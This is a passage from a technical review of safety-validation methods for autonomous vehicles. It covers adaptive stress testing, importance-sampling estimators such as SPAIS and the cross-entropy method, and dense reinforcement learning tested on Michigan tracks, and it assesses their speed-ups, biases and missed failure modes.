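The first change is to count a collision only if the car behaved improperly beforehand. Corso and colleagues defined improper behaviour using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for what each road user must do when two come dangerously close. With their settings, a car travelling at 11 metres per second has a safe distance of about 9 metres from a stationary obstacle, the distance it needs to stop under firm braking. If the gaps along and across the road both become unsafe, the car must respond, for example by braking at no less than a set rate. Each time step in which it fails to respond as required is improper, and a collision counts only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold.

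They trained the program on a crossing with one pedestrian, then drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from it and kept those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. With the new one, the car drove improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the run. In one run, sensor noise led the car not to stop at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. The new reward favors improper driving, so this shift is largely expected, but it does show that real faults can lead to collisions in this scenario.

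(The published formula appears to contain a sign error. For runs without a qualifying collision, it deducts more when the car drove improperly for longer, although the stated purpose is to guide the search towards improper driving.)

The second change rewards the program for finding collisions unlike those it has already found. To measure the dissimilarity between two paths, the method divides each into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres. If those distances are 0, 1 and 2 metres, the dissimilarity is 1 metre. The reward for a new collision increases with its average dissimilarity from the earlier ones.

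Corso and colleagues tried this with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing, and set tree search to return 25 failures. Coming within half a metre counted as a failure, even without contact. Both versions ran for the same number of iterations.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| The leading car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
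| The second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The search found three failure modes instead of one, and both new modes point to weaknesses in the cars. However, 15 of the 25 failures were still ones that a car cannot prevent. These counts come from one comparison, so another run might divide the 25 differently. Rewarding variety also works against the original aim of finding the most likely failure, since an unusual collision can now outscore a more likely one that resembles an earlier result. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2019) also reports more diverse failures at a crossing from tree search with a modified reward.

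Both papers used ordinary adaptive stress testing as their baseline rather than random sampling, so their results show how to correct a bias that the adaptive search had introduced. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work.

### Starting from failures in a cheaper simulator

The crossing simulator was simple enough to run for a million steps or more. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) explain in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* that early versions of the method multiplied this computation because they searched from scratch for each starting condition. The program could not use what it had learned about a pedestrian starting 2.0 metres away when it searched for failures with one starting at 2.1. The revised version uses a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps. This version can learn across starting conditions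 and does not need access to the simulator's internal state.

Each step takes longer in a detailed simulator, which models the car's sensors and physics closely. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) includes a trial on one such simulator, NVIDIA's DriveSim, in which 4,060 steps took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, the 800,000 steps that deep learning used on the crossing would take 82 days, and one average tree search from the first start would take well over a year.

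The 2021 method first runs the ordinary search in a crude simulator that takes little compute, and records the disturbances that led to a failure. Replaying them in the detailed simulator may not work, since the car might brake slightly earlier there and stop in time. The method therefore adapts the recording with the backward algorithm, which learns a task by starting from its end and working backward.

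Suppose the recorded failure takes 50 steps. The program starts in the detailed simulator at step 45 of the recording, where a little trial and error over the remaining five steps is enough to reproduce the collision. It then starts at step 40 and has to learn how to reach step 45, but it has already learned the last five steps. It keeps starting earlier until it can cause the failure from the beginning of the run. Learning the whole run at once would be much slower, because nearly all early attempts would end without a collision and give little indication of which disturbance to change.

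In four case studies, the two simulators differed in ways such as time-step length. The backward algorithm found failures with fewer steps in the detailed simulator than a search that ran only there. This comparison excludes steps in the simpler simulator, which is reasonable when each of those steps takes almost no computation. The trial on DriveSim showed that the method could run on an industrial simulator, but one trial is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

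This method saves computation but biases the search towards failures that the simpler simulator can represent, as the paper acknowledges. A crude simulator may describe a pedestrian only by position and velocity. It could not represent a failure in which low sun blinds the camera, so the program would have no recording of one to start from. Random sampling in the detailed simulator would be slow, but it could find such a failure.

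### Multi-lane roads and the disappearing likelihood term

These car experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and most used simple driving models at a crossing. *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles in highways* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2024) moved the method to a four-lane road with 40 vehicles and a speed limit of 25 metres per second. The tested car still followed formulas, but could also change lanes and take account of traffic behind it. The program made surrounding vehicles speed up, slow down, hold their speed or change lanes in either direction.

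The new reward has two parts at each step. The first increases as nearby vehicles' time to collision with the tested car gets shorter. With a threshold of 2 seconds, a vehicle 8 seconds from impact scores 0.25, one 4 seconds away scores 0.5, and one within the threshold scores 1. The program takes the logarithm of the average score. The second part rewards the surrounding vehicles for keeping clear of one another, because a pile-up among them removes cars that could have tested the system.

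Trinh and colleagues gave the first part a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Of the weights they tried, these produced the mix of crash types closest to that in Californian reports of autonomous vehicle crashes. Rear-end collisions made up 56% of simulated crashes and 52% of reported ones, while lane-change collisions made up 22% of simulated crashes and 26% of reported ones.

The search found 1,087 crashes with the new reward, 63% more than the 665 it found with the 2018 reward. It found 888 with only the first part of the new reward and 766 with only the second. Trinh and colleagues did not run random search, so the 63% is a gain over an older adaptive method. A comparison with random search matters here because crashes were common. If the counts come from the 40,000 time steps they describe for the scenario, even the old reward produced a crash about every 60 steps, and random lane changes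 in dense traffic might have produced plenty too.

In 742 of the 1,087 crashes (68%), a vehicle coming from behind hit the tested car, compared with 75% under the old reward. In the example Trinh and colleagues describe, the tested car slows for the vehicle ahead, cannot move left because another is approaching, and gets hit from the rear. It is hard to see what the car should have done differently. The reward contains no test of responsibility like the one Corso and colleagues introduced five years earlier.

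It also contains no term for the probability of a manoeuvre. The program is not penalised for making a neighbouring vehicle brake for no reason, provided that the vehicle stays clear of other traffic. Restricting vehicles to five ordinary manoeuvres rules out some of the strangest behaviour, and matching the Californian mix of crash types is a useful check on the whole set, but neither makes any individual crash likely. Despite its name, the 2024 framework searches for many crashes rather than for the most probable one, as the original method did.

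Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, observe that existing methods struggle to produce collisions that are both realistic and diverse. They return to tree search, with natural behaviour and physically feasible paths as separate objectives. Such a search can reject scenarios in which a neighbouring vehicle brakes for no reason, but a score for natural behaviour does not give the probability of the collision.

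## State-dependent sampling for estimating how often a vehicle fails

A developer who has found a likely collision still doesn't know how often the car would crash. In December 2024, Delecki and colleagues published SPAIS (State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling), which estimates that rate with a learned proposal distribution that changes with the driving situation. In a simple pedestrian-crossing scenario, its typical error was about a third of the error from sampling the nominal distribution with the same number of runs.

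### Why the driving situation affects precision

Suppose a crossing lasts ten time steps. In each step the pedestrian turns towards the car with nominal probability 0.1, and the car hits the pedestrian only if this happens in each of the last three steps. The true failure probability is 0.1³, or 0.001.

A uniform sampler gives turning and not turning a probability of 0.5 each at every step. A state-dependent sampler uses these probabilities only in the last three steps, when the car is close, and uses the nominal probabilities before that. With either sampler, one run in eight ends in a collision.

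With the state-dependent sampler, every collision has the weight (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008, because the first seven steps each contribute a ratio of 1. With the uniform sampler, each of those seven steps multiplies the weight by 0.2 if the pedestrian turned and by 1.8 if not. A collision's weight can therefore range from 0.0000001 to 0.49, depending on movements that had nothing to do with the crash.

Both estimates are right on average, but the uniform sampler needs about 36 times as many runs as the state-dependent sampler for the same precision, even though it finds just as many collisions. Compared with nominal sampling, the uniform sampler is about four times as efficient and the state-dependent sampler is about 140 times as efficient.

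### Cross-entropy sampling

Testers rarely know beforehand which moments matter, so the sampler has to learn them from its own runs. The cross-entropy method is a common way to do this. It runs a batch of scenarios, ranks them by danger and keeps a fixed share, say the most dangerous 10%, even if none of them failed. It then fits a new proposal to those runs, weighting each run by its importance weight, and repeats the process until all the runs it keeps are failures.

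Suppose the car crashes if it misjudges a cyclist's position by more than 4 standard deviations to the left. Under a nominal bell curve, this has probability 0.0000317. In the first batch, the worst 10% of errors average 1.75 standard deviations, so the second proposal is a bell curve centred at 1.75. If its width stays the same, the next two are centred at about 3.3 and 4.2, and more than half of the runs drawn from the last one end in a crash.

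O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used the method to test a complete neural driving system on a simulated highway. Before each run, the sampler chose the other vehicles' starting positions and speeds and the parameters of the models that drove them, which the team had fitted to recorded traffic. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as nominal sampling, but because it chose all these values in advance, it could not respond to what happened during the run.

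As a baseline, Delecki and colleagues use a version that draws new disturbances at every step from the same learned bell curve, whatever the situation.

### How SPAIS learns its proposal

SPAIS replaces that fixed bell curve with one that two small neural networks compute from the current state s. At the crossing, the state has eight numbers, and the bell curve covers five disturbances x: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and the car's errors in perceiving the pedestrian. Delecki and colleagues first train the networks to reproduce the nominal distribution, so the earliest runs resemble ordinary ones.

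The per-step ratios that make up a run's weight therefore depend on the state too:

w = d(x₁ | s₁)/q(x₁ | s₁) × d(x₂ | s₂)/q(x₂ | s₂) × … × d(x_T | s_T)/q(x_T | s_T)

As before, d and q are the nominal and proposal probabilities, and T is the number of steps. The car follows the same rules under both distributions, so its behaviour cancels out and the tester doesn't need to know how the driving software works.

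SPAIS adjusts the networks to maximize the average log probability of the disturbances in failing runs. Leaving out a kind of failure lowers this average sharply, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number. But at the start there are hardly any failures to learn from. SPAIS addresses this shortage in two ways.

One is a smoothed definition of failure. Normally a run counts as 1 if its danger score f reaches the threshold γ, and as 0 otherwise. During training, it counts as

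1 / (1 + e^(−(f − γ)/0.01))

A run exactly at the threshold counts as 0.5, one 0.01 short of it counts as 0.27, and one 0.05 short counts as 0.007. Near misses can therefore guide the search before it finds any failures.

The other is an accept-or-reject step. SPAIS keeps a set of runs to learn from, and in each round it generates one challenger for every run in the set. It multiplies each run's importance weight by its smoothed failure value, and the challenger replaces the current run with probability

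min(1, challenger's result / current run's result)

If the current run's result is 0.002 and the challenger's is 0.006, the challenger always replaces it. If the challenger's result is 0.0005, it replaces the current run a quarter of the time. A high result means that the run is common among the target failures but the proposal seldom generates it. Over many rounds, the set comes to resemble a sample of real failures, each appearing roughly as often as it would under the nominal distribution.

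After each round, SPAIS retrains the networks on the updated set and draws the next batch. The final estimate uses every run from every round, including those the accept-or-reject step discarded. It returns to the strict definition of failure, so the smoothing affects where SPAIS samples but not what counts as a failure. Unlike EpiTESTER's simulation budget, SPAIS's includes the training runs.

### Results at the crossing

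Delecki and colleagues compared SPAIS with nominal (Monte Carlo) sampling, the cross-entropy method and PG-AIS, a reinforcement-learning sampler whose proposal also depends on the state. They tested each method in ten trials of 50,000 runs and used 10 million nominal runs to estimate the true failure probability.

Relative error is the estimate minus the true value, divided by the true value, so −0.5 means the estimate was half the true value. Its average over the trials measures bias, and the figure after ± is its spread. Absolute error is relative error without the sign.

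| Method | Crossing, relative error | Crossing, absolute error | Pendulum, relative error | Pendulum, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.15 ± 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.39 ± 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.22 ± 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.53 |
| PG-AIS | −0.26 ± 0.55 | 0.41 | −0.41 ± 0.28 | 0.47 |
| SPAIS | −0.02 ± 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.06 |

With the crossing's failure probability of 0.000059, a Monte Carlo trial produces 50,000 × 0.000059 = 2.95 failures on average. Two failures make the estimate 32% too low, and four make it 36% too high. The average error of 0.15 is due to chance, since Monte Carlo estimates are unbiased. It corresponds to about 34 failures across the ten trials, where 29 or 30 would be typical.

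SPAIS's average error of −0.02 is too small to distinguish from zero, because the "true" value is itself uncertain by about 4%: the 10 million runs used to estimate it contained only about 590 failures. The spread is more informative. Monte Carlo would need about a million runs to match SPAIS's spread of 0.13, roughly 20 times as many as SPAIS used.

The cross-entropy method's estimates had a slightly smaller spread than those of SPAIS, but they clustered around a value 22% too low. Both methods' proposals steered the pedestrian into the road, towards the car. SPAIS's runs were more alike, and the pedestrian in them slowed down to stay in front of the car for longer.

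The other two systems were for aircraft, and SPAIS had the lowest error on both. Delecki and colleagues conclude that it at least halves the baselines' variance, which they measure by absolute error. That holds for three of the four systems, but in aircraft collision avoidance the error fell only from 0.26 to 0.18.

### Ten trials that agree on the wrong answer

The pendulum is a rod that a controller must keep upright during 20 steps of random pushes. It fails if it tips more than 45 degrees to either side, which happens with probability 0.0000196.

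The cross-entropy proposal pushed in only one direction, so it sampled only one of the two failure modes. Missing half the failures should give an error of about −0.5, and the trials averaged −0.54 with a spread of only 0.05. A tester who repeated the estimate ten times without knowing the true value would have seen close agreement and trusted the result.

A sampler that ignores the state cannot easily produce falls in both directions. A bell curve centred to the left produces falls to the left. A wide one centred at zero can produce both, but its pushes often cancel out. SPAIS learned to push the rod further in whichever direction it was already leaning. This rule produces both kinds of fall because the first few random pushes determine which way the rod goes.

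In the cyclist example, suppose an error of more than 4 standard deviations to the right also causes a crash, which doubles the true probability to 0.0000633. The tester's proposal is a bell curve centred 4 standard deviations to the left. It can produce errors to the right, so the estimate is formally unbiased, but the probability of a crash on that side is about 6 in 10 quadrillion per run. A sample of 50,000 runs will almost certainly not include one. The estimate therefore settles at 0.0000317, half the true value, and the tester would not notice because the variation among the runs suggests an error of only about 1%.

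If such a run did occur, its weight would be at least about 26 billion, and the estimated probability would exceed 500,000. Importance sampling is right on average only because these impossibly high estimates, which a tester will almost certainly never see, offset the low ones.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this for a two-sided failure. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error estimated from the data most likely stays modest. In one test, their simplest cross-entropy sampler found only one of two failure regions and underestimated the probability by about 50%, although its estimated error was below 5% in most settings.

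A proposal that depends on the state can still find failures on only one side. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced PG-AIS and tested it on the same pendulum. With one state-dependent proposal, PG-AIS had an error of −0.51 ± 0.02, so it too found only one side, and did so more consistently than the cross-entropy method. With two proposals, each of which specialised in one side, the error was −0.04 ± 0.12. In the SPAIS comparison, PG-AIS had an error of −0.41, which is closer to the one-proposal result, so a version with two proposals might have been a stronger baseline.

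### Perception errors: a flat 50% against a learned sampler

An estimate can also be far too low when the proposal reaches every kind of failure but samples the likely ones extremely rarely. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) tested an automatic emergency brake in CARLA. The tested car started 15 metres behind another car and followed it at 70 kilometres per hour. When the leading car stopped, the tested car had to detect it and brake. A gap of less than 2 metres counted as a crash.

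The detector was a neural network for photographs of real traffic, and rendered images look too different from these to test it fairly. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore replaced it with a perception error model, a small network that predicts how likely the detector is to notice a vehicle. Its inputs are 14 numbers that describe the vehicle's type, position, rotation and how much of it is hidden. At each of 100 steps, the simulator randomly draws "detected" or "missed" according to the predicted probability.

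The learned sampler varied the probability of detection with the distance between the cars. It was trained in ten stages of 100 runs each, followed by another 100 runs for the estimate. The baseline sampled the two outcomes uniformly, with a 50% chance of detection at every step.

| Sampler | Runs in the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
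| Flat 50% | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Flat 50% | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned, by distance | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The flat sampler found more crashes than the learned sampler, but its estimate of how often the vehicle fails, based on 100 runs, was lower by a factor of 10³³. It made the vehicle miss the other car throughout the drive, including when that car was too far away for a miss to matter. If each miss has a nominal probability of 1%, the average likelihood of the flat sampler's crashes corresponds to about 43 misses per run. The learned sampler's crashes correspond to about nine, because it left detection almost unchanged until the cars were close.

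The likely crashes are those with few misses, and the flat sampler almost never produced one. Its standard error over ten repetitions was only 18% of the estimate, so these repetitions also gave similar but wrong estimates. With ten times as many runs, the estimate rose about 18,000-fold.

The learned estimate is much better, but its accuracy is unknown, because at a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ Monte Carlo would take about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash. The standard error was 76% of the estimate. Two other ways of scoring danger during training gave 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which supports the order of magnitude within this model.

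It is more doubtful whether the model describes a real detector. It treats misses as independent given the scene, but successive images 0.05 seconds apart are nearly identical, and whatever hid the car in one may well hide it in the next. As an illustration, Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would miss 20 images in a row with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. If a miss always lasted for all 20 images, the probability would be 0.01. Innes and Ramamoorthy also acknowledge that their model omits false alarms and factors such as weather and time of day.

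### Safeguards against missed failures

Defensive sampling, a long-standing precaution, draws some of the runs from the nominal distribution. If a tenth of the runs are nominal, no weight can exceed 10. In the cyclist example, this reduces a possible weight of 26 billion to 10. That limits how extreme the estimate can get, but 5,000 nominal runs would still have only about a 15% chance of including a crash on the missing side. Corso and colleagues found that defensive sampling did not help on the pendulum.

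Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, computes an upper bound on the failure probability instead of estimating it directly. It assumes that if a scenario is safe, every milder one is safe too. For example, if the car copes with the leading car braking at 6 metres per second squared on a road with a wetness of 50, it should also cope with braking at 4 and a wetness of 30. One safe run therefore rules out failure across a whole rectangle of milder conditions. The method treats all remaining conditions as possible failures, so unexplored regions make the result too high rather than too low.

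The boundary between cleared and uncleared conditions is jagged. Deep-PrAE trains a neural network to draw a smoother one that still encloses all uncleared conditions. It then finds the most likely point in each part of the enclosed region, centers a bell curve on each, and uses the combined curves as the proposal. In a test with a car following another for a minute, the jagged boundary had 5,644 such points and the smooth one had 42. Nominal sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The simplest cross-entropy sampler gave stable estimates, but they were lower than those of more flexible samplers, which suggests it missed some failures.

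The guarantee depends on the assumption about milder scenarios. That assumption suits braking, but it fails for a pedestrian's speed, because neither raising nor lowering the speed consistently makes the scenario milder. Someone who crosses at 1.2 metres per second may be in front of the car when it arrives, while someone faster has already reached the other side and someone slower has not yet stepped into its path.

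An upper bound may also be too loose to show which of two similar prototypes is safer. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason for returning to a direct estimate in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*. Their method reached a relative error of 10% with 43 times fewer samples than nominal sampling, but unlike an upper bound, it doesn't protect against underestimating the failure rate.

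Another option is to use some of the tests for exploration. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* fits a Gaussian process to the test results and chooses new tests by three rules, which target the points where the model is most uncertain, the predicted edges of failure regions, and the insides of those regions. The first rule leads to tests in places where nothing has failed yet. The method also works when the failure detector gives only a yes or no, whereas the cross-entropy method needs a graded score. But its runway detection example had just two parameters, and the crossing has 500 random quantities per run, which makes exploration much harder.

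Missed failure regions remain a concern in recent statistical work outside driving. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that two other adaptive samplers gave biased estimates, and that the bias tended to grow as failures became rarer and samples fewer. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test function with three failure regions, one of which becomes easy to miss as failures get rarer.

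### Simple driving models and a commercial truck

Delecki and colleagues simulated a crossing with one pedestrian and a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, the same kind of formula used in the 2018 stress tests. Deep-PrAE's car-following test also used this formula. Such models run fast enough to provide a true failure rate for checking an estimator, but results from them are poor evidence that the estimator would work on real driving software.

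Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the same formula for a four-way intersection with random starting positions and routes. They ran up to 707 million nominal simulations per scenario to learn what the real failures looked like. When the other car came from the same road as the tested car, the probability of failure was 0.00000145, and the cross-entropy method found no failures.

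In the other three scenarios, Wang and colleagues measured coverage, roughly the share of real failures that have a generated failure close by. Coverage was between 0.24 and 0.48 for the cross-entropy method and between 0.43 and 0.90 for a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step. In the scenario where the cross-entropy method caused more crashes per run than the diffusion model (1.3% against 0.5%), its coverage was about half the diffusion model's. They did not calculate a failure rate from either set of samples.

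In July 2026, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reported the first test of this family of methods on commercial software. The test used a truck planner from Torc Robotics, with another vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck. The sampler added errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. In nominal sampling, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of runs, while the commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 runs. A sampler that works on the Intelligent Driver Model may therefore have far fewer failures to learn from on a commercial planner.

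Adaptive stress testing made the truck crash in 95% of 300 runs, but the crashes all followed a similar pattern. A diffusion model caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but these were more varied and much more likely under the nominal distribution. Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and attributed the other five to the planner.

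Neither method produced a failure rate. From the 2,000 safe runs, a tester can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.15%. Each run took about 47 seconds, so the 50,000 runs that SPAIS used at the crossing would take about 27 days on one machine. Estimating a lower failure rate could take more runs.

Even then, the estimate would depend on the nominal distribution. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a specification might allow, with a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, rather than measuring the truck's real errors. A rate based on those assumptions would describe a truck with barely acceptable sensors, and a truck with better ones should crash less often. Other researchers have used dense reinforcement learning to apply weighted sampling to a real car on a test track, but no published study yet seems to have tested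 SPAIS on commercial driving software.

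## Adversarial traffic in simulation and on a test track: dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used weighted sampling to test a real car on two tracks in Michigan, among virtual vehicles that occasionally did something dangerous. They report that their method estimates a crash rate a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. The lower figure comes from simulation and the higher from the tracks, where the virtual traffic followed simpler rules.

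### One dangerous vehicle at a time

The nominal distribution comes from recordings of human drivers in Michigan. Ten times a second, each vehicle on the simulated highway draws one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. The probabilities depend on where the other vehicles are and how fast they are moving.

The test changes these probabilities only at critical moments, and only for the vehicle that poses the greatest threat. To find that vehicle, the program multiplies the nominal probability of a manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. Suppose a car in the next lane has a 0.001 probability of cutting in, which would cause a crash 30% of the time, and the car ahead has a 0.0001 probability of braking hard, which would cause a crash 90% of the time. The products are 0.0003 and 0.00009,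 so the program picks the car in the next lane.

A neural network then sets the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre, from 0.001 to 0.999, and the vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remainder in their usual proportions. If the network raises the probability of a cut-in from 0.001 to 0.2, a run in which the vehicle cuts in gets a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, and a run in which it doesn't gets 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. Every other vehicle and every uncritical moment contributes a factor of 1, so the weights don't compound over thousands of draws.

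### Training on critical moments only

Ordinary deep reinforcement learning struggles to train such a network. After each run, it adjusts the probability of every action taken, based on the run's outcome. But in most steps, nothing the surrounding vehicles do can affect whether the car crashes. The adjustments for those steps average to zero over many runs, but in any one run they are random noise that outweighs the few informative adjustments.

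Dense reinforcement learning deletes uncritical states and connects each critical state directly to the next one. In theory, a state is uncritical if the expected outcome is the same whatever the vehicles do next. In practice, the program identifies uncritical states by estimating the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second.

In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, 7 are critical and each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The total variance is 1,000 if the program uses every step and 7 if it uses only the critical ones, a cut of 99.3%. The average adjustment stays the same because the deleted terms average zero. Feng and colleagues prove that deleting uncritical steps never changes the average and never increases the variance. To prove that the variance falls in proportion to the share of steps kept, they also assume that critical and uncritical steps are about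 equally noisy, which they consider reasonable early in training.

The first test of the method used a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points for every crash. The dense version removed 80.5% of runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps. It learned to cause more crashes, while ordinary deep reinforcement learning with the same settings made no progress. In one crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 28 uncritical steps later another vehicle moved into the tested car's path. With those steps removed, the reward for the crash passed directly back to the cut-in.

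A manoeuvre that becomes dangerous only after several seconds may count as uncritical under a one-second measure, and the program would then delete a step needed for training.

### A reward for precise estimates

Causing as many crashes as possible doesn't give a good estimate of the crash rate, so the main experiments use a different reward:

−(1 if the car crashes, otherwise 0) × weight under the learned policy × weight under the policy that collects the data

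This reward penalises crashes with large weights most, because they make the estimate noisy. Raising the cut-in probability from 0.001 to 0.2 divides the weight of a crash after a cut-in by 200. Raising it to 0.999 would shrink that weight further, but a crash after the vehicle stayed in its lane would then have a weight of about 999, so the network has to balance the two weights.

The policy that collects the training data never changes, and gives the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 0.01. If the network collected its own data, it could improve its score by no longer producing the crashes that lower the score most. When Feng and colleagues tried this version, it caused more and more crashes during training, but the finished sampler underestimated the crash rate.

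### Simulated tests and track tests

The reported speed-up is the number of tests needed in nominal traffic divided by the number needed in the altered traffic, for the same precision. The target is a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimate. If p is the probability of a crash per test, nominal sampling needs about

(1.645/0.3)² / p ≈ 30/p

tests, which is enough to see about 30 crashes. The crash rates in the table come from applying this formula to the reported numbers of nominal tests.

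| Test | Crashes per million nominal tests | Nominal tests needed | Tests needed with dense learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 0.16 | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 4 km | 3.2 | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 18 | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 3.4 | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
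| Real car, highway track | 1.2 | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 1.4 | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the altered traffic raised the share of tests with a crash from 0.000000158 to 0.00321, a 20,000-fold increase. It sped up estimation of the crash rate only 2,100-fold, about a tenth as much, because crashes have unequal weights in the estimate. With equal weights, about 30 crashes would be enough for the target precision, but 91,000 tests at this rate contain about 290.

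Feng and colleagues checked the two-lane estimate against 234 million simulations in nominal traffic, and the results agreed. This rules out a large bias in the estimate. A small bias could still go undetected, because the simulations contained only about 37 crashes, which leaves the reference rate uncertain by about 27% either way.

### What the speed-up leaves out

The test counts exclude training. Feng and colleagues trained on 500 processor cores and collected 60,000 time steps in each training iteration. At highway speed, a 400-metre test lasts roughly 120 steps, so one iteration involves about as much driving as 500 tests. If training took 1,000 iterations, for example, it would add the equivalent of 500,000 tests to the 91,000 and reduce the speed-up from 2,100 to about 320. A tester can spread the training over several driving models by reusing the trained traffic. When Feng and colleagues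 tested a second model in the same traffic without retraining, they still needed about a thousand times fewer tests.

The comparison is also only with nominal sampling. It gives no indication of how the method would perform against SPAIS or the cross-entropy method.

### A real car among virtual vehicles

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and an urban route at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has roundabouts and intersections. Roadside radios sent the car's position to a simulator, which moved the virtual vehicles in response and sent their positions back. The average delay was 33 milliseconds. The team also drew the virtual vehicles into the car's camera images, but Autoware received their positions directly from the simulator. The experiment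 therefore tested how the car planned and moved, but not whether it could detect other vehicles.

The car needed 156 laps of the highway loop and 117 of the urban route to reach the target precision. Even if all crashes had equal weights, that precision would require a virtual crash in at least 16% of highway laps and 20% of urban laps, or about 25 laps on each track.

The speed-up on the test tracks is roughly a hundred times larger than in simulation because the traffic was simpler, not because the car was real. Feng and colleagues explain that their full traffic model would still have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university research group. On the tracks, they replaced it with randomised versions of two simple formulas, including the Intelligent Driver Model. The hundred-thousand-fold speed-up therefore applies to simplified traffic, and a developer who needs realistic traffic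 should expect a gain closer to the thousandfold one.

The figure of 25 million nominal laps, or 100 million kilometres, is a calculation. Nobody drove those laps, so the track estimates have no independent check like the one for the two-lane simulation. Such a check matters because an importance sampler can appear precise while missing a failure mode.

### Adapting the traffic to the tested car

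To judge which manoeuvres are dangerous, the program needs a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the tested car. If the surrogate drives too differently from the car, the estimated crash rate can be wrong. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, built altered traffic around a cautious surrogate and used it to test a less cautious driver. The estimate did not reach the true crash rate, probably because the traffic left out situations that were dangerous only for the less cautious driver.

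The remedy uses three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles. The fixed version gives each a weight of one third. The adaptive version, AdaTE, adjusts the weights to match the tested car's observed behavior. For example, if two surrogates predict crash probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 in some situation and the tested car's is 0.5, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 reproduce it exactly. AdaTE searches for the weights that fit best over all the critical situations it has visited, and concentrates its tests where the surrogates' predictions have the largest errors.

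Yang and colleagues tested three drivers in an overtaking scenario where the car ahead may pull out while the tested car is passing it. The precision target was again 30%.

| Tested driver | Nominal tests | Fixed mixture | AdaTE | Saving over the fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million | 38% |
| Recalibrated Intelligent Driver Model | 70 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million | 22% |
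| Driver trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million | 36% |

AdaTE needed between 35,000 and 49,000 tests to determine its weights. Including these tests in its totals would change the savings only slightly, to 37%, 19% and 35%.

The fixed mixture, whose probabilities depend on the driving situation but not on the results of earlier tests, was 27 to 36 times faster than nominal sampling. Adapting it to the particular driver made it a further 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. In this experiment, state-dependent sampling therefore contributed far more than adaptation did.

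The first driver was also an easy case because it was identical to one of the surrogates, and AdaTE correctly gave that surrogate a weight of 0.95. The third driver resembles a real system more closely, so its 36% saving is more informative. No choice of weights can help if the tested car has a weakness that none of the surrogates shares. Yang and colleagues' proof that the learning works assumes that the surrogates together cover every situation in which the tested car could crash.

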